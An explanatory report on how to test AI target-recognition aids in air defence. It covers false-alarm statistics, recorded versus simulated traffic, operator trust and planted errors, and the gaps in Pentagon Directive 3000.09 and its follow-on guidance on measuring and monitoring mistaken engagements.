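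Testers should still include many passes by common groups. One false alarm in 1,000 passes by cruising airliners is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.47 per cent. Because these airliners make up 90 per cent of the traffic, they could add 0.43 percentage points to the weighted false alarm rate, rather than the estimated 0.09.

The method depends on knowing the groups and their weights. Before the invasion of Iraq, few people could have said how often a Tornado's transponder would fail without a cockpit warning. The estimate also omits any group that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

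Recorded traffic can supply some of the cases that scenario writers forget, such as late, off-course and badly equipped aircraft. It is also easy to label, since almost none of the aircraft were attackers. But recorded aircraft can't respond to a radio call or turn away after a warning. Peacetime recordings also lack jamming and damaged aircraft, and they contain few friendly jets returning from a raid.

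Simulation can cover cases that are too dangerous or expensive to fly, including large attacks and an airliner on a collision course with a ship. It can also generate as many passes as the testers like, which makes it tempting to misuse the 3/n rule. A million clean simulated passes show only that the software handles the tracks the simulator produces. They would not have revealed the electromagnetic interference that Hawley blames for the false missile on 2 April 2003, unless a programmer had already known about it and added it to the simulation.

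Recordings are best for measuring the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and simulations are best for representing attackers and known dangerous combinations. A smaller number of live flights can then show whether the simulated tracks resemble real ones.

Test cases also have to come from scenes the system has not seen in training. Shaya's network for recognising vehicles did far worse on new scenes than on new images of familiar ones. Evaluators who split one collection of images at random would have seen only the better score. They should hold out whole sites or whole days of recording instead.

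### Testing the operator together with the system

Under label shift, a fixed model has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in the field as in the test, but a person doesn't, because people move their criterion when the mix changes. In the road-hazard experiment, drivers who received feedback after every answer missed about twice as many hazards when hazards were rare, but raised far fewer false alarms. Testing them only on the even mix would have overestimated both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate when hazards were rare.

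Comparable military results are not public, but medicine has a good design to copy. Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known cancers to a screening service's ordinary work, so they could measure how often readers missed cancers at a realistic prevalence. Air defence testers could similarly add simulated attackers to real traffic during quiet watches and count how many the crew detected.

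Operators also learn from the test how far to trust an automated aid. In a balanced test of the system in the first table, an operator who accepted every alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time. Where 1 per cent of tracks are hostile, two alarms in three are false, and an operator may start dismissing alarms, including real ones.

If the aid is almost never wrong, testers rarely see an operator deal with a mistake. At one false alarm per 20,000 flights, collecting 60 false alarms would take 1.2 million flights. Testers therefore have to plant errors, such as a missile label on a friendly jet. If they plant too many, the operator becomes suspicious and catches more errors than an operator in the field would. A crew that has caught one planted error will look for the next, so it's better to test 60 crews once each than one crew 60 times.

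Splitting the problem in this way makes very low error rates easier to demonstrate:

rate of mistaken engagements = aid's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms the crew accepts

If the aid raises no false alarms in 3,000 independent passes, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. If none of the 60 crews fires on a planted error, crews probably accept fewer than 5 per cent of false alarms. Multiplying these bounds gives an upper limit of 0.005 per cent on the rate of mistaken engagements, or about two in 41,000 flights, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about 60,000 passes without a mistaken engagement to establish the same limit.

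Planting errors in a test set works as a shortcut only if they are as hard to catch as real ones. That is difficult to guarantee, because if an aid made no mistakes in 3,000 passes, testers have no real ones to imitate.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023. It covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own and semi-autonomous weapons that identify possible targets for an operator to choose from. The 2024 manual adds detail on operational tests.

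| Subject | Department of Defense directive | Department of Defense manual |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Test data that represent operations, some of them withheld from developers |
| Harmless objects | Senior reviewers check that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets" | No mention of civilian objects |
| Mistaken attacks | Reduce them to "acceptable levels", with no figure | No limit on the false-alarm rate |
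| Operators | Training and understandable displays | Whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour |
| After fielding | Monitor changes that call for more testing | Detect changes in the data promptly |

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This would cover hitting either an airliner or a friendly jet when the crew meant to hit an attacker. The directive also states that reducing such mistakes does not mean "never engaging targets", which is sensible because failing to engage a real target matters too. But it does not set an acceptable rate of unintended engagements, and it gives a senior official the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

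Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) noticed that officials had softened the requirement for tests and training, which once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. The new wording is more accurate statistically, since no finite test can ensure a zero error rate. But without a number, "sufficient confidence" could mean 500 clean passes or 123,000.

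Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles appears to qualify. Exempt systems still need realistic testing, but they can skip the review that includes the explicit check on risks to non-targets.

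The manual's strongest guidance is on keeping test data independent. Developers can see one test set, while testers keep a second that shares no cases with the training data and includes unfamiliar examples. Testers can also judge a test by how much its data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will be used. They must record which data are real and which are synthetic, and plan simulations for "infrequent and dangerous conditions".

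A test team could follow all of this and still include very few harmless tracks, because "operationally representative" could refer to the proportions of hostile and harmless tracks, the variety within each, or both. For a test set, variety matters more, since evaluators can correct the proportions afterwards. The manual also mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test methods mature.

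The Department of Defense has separate guidance for tests during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats "calibrated trust" as critical, meaning that operators should trust a system about as much as it deserves. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems with little or no operator involvement. Removing the operator removes the second factor in the calculation above, so the system's own false-alarm rate would have to be far lower.

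According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for Pentagon programme staff, tests should stress a system to at least the limits of its expected mission. For a system that has to avoid hitting friendly jets, a sky full of returning ones, some with broken transponders, is as much a limit as a large number of attackers. Testers could easily miss this if they read the guidance as a request for more attackers.

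CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a precision of 98 per cent can fall to 32 per cent in the field.

### Faster approvals and rules still in motion

Several of these rules are changing. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may remain classified. In mid-September, Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive.

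The operator's role may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If operators become monitors, tests will have to measure how well they catch rare errors, which is the hardest part of the system to measure.

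The US Defense Department is trying to speed up approval of weapons against small drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that requires officials to use existing test results when another unit faces the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also grant interim approvals where tests suggest a low or manageable risk.

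A hit rate measured at one base can reasonably be reused at another, since a given drone should look much the same at both. But two bases with the same threat can have very different harmless traffic. A system that raised no false alarms in a desert could encounter flocks of birds, hobby drones and police helicopters near a city. Officials could still reuse the desert results if testers had recorded false alarms by type of object, because the missing types would be obvious.

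### Who checks after fielding?

A system in use meets more harmless traffic in a month than most tests could provide. If crews recorded every false label, including those they caught in time, evaluators could estimate the false-alarm rate from tens of thousands of real flights and see which types of aircraft caused the false alarms.

It is uncertain whether anyone will do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 under way.

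The audit also found that the Pentagon had filled only three of ten authorised posts in the division that helps teach its AI guidelines. That division doesn't run tests, so the figure doesn't show how many people are available to design a test set or count false alarms. But project officials told the auditors that more access to this kind of expertise would help them.

Offices that study harm to civilians have lost capacity too. According to Defense News, an inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that staff had left or moved to other work and that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm. Without such data, evaluators would find it hard to tell whether a system's false alarms were killing people.

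Crews also have to pass on the errors they catch. Patriot units didn't share their anomalies in 2003, so nobody could add them up.
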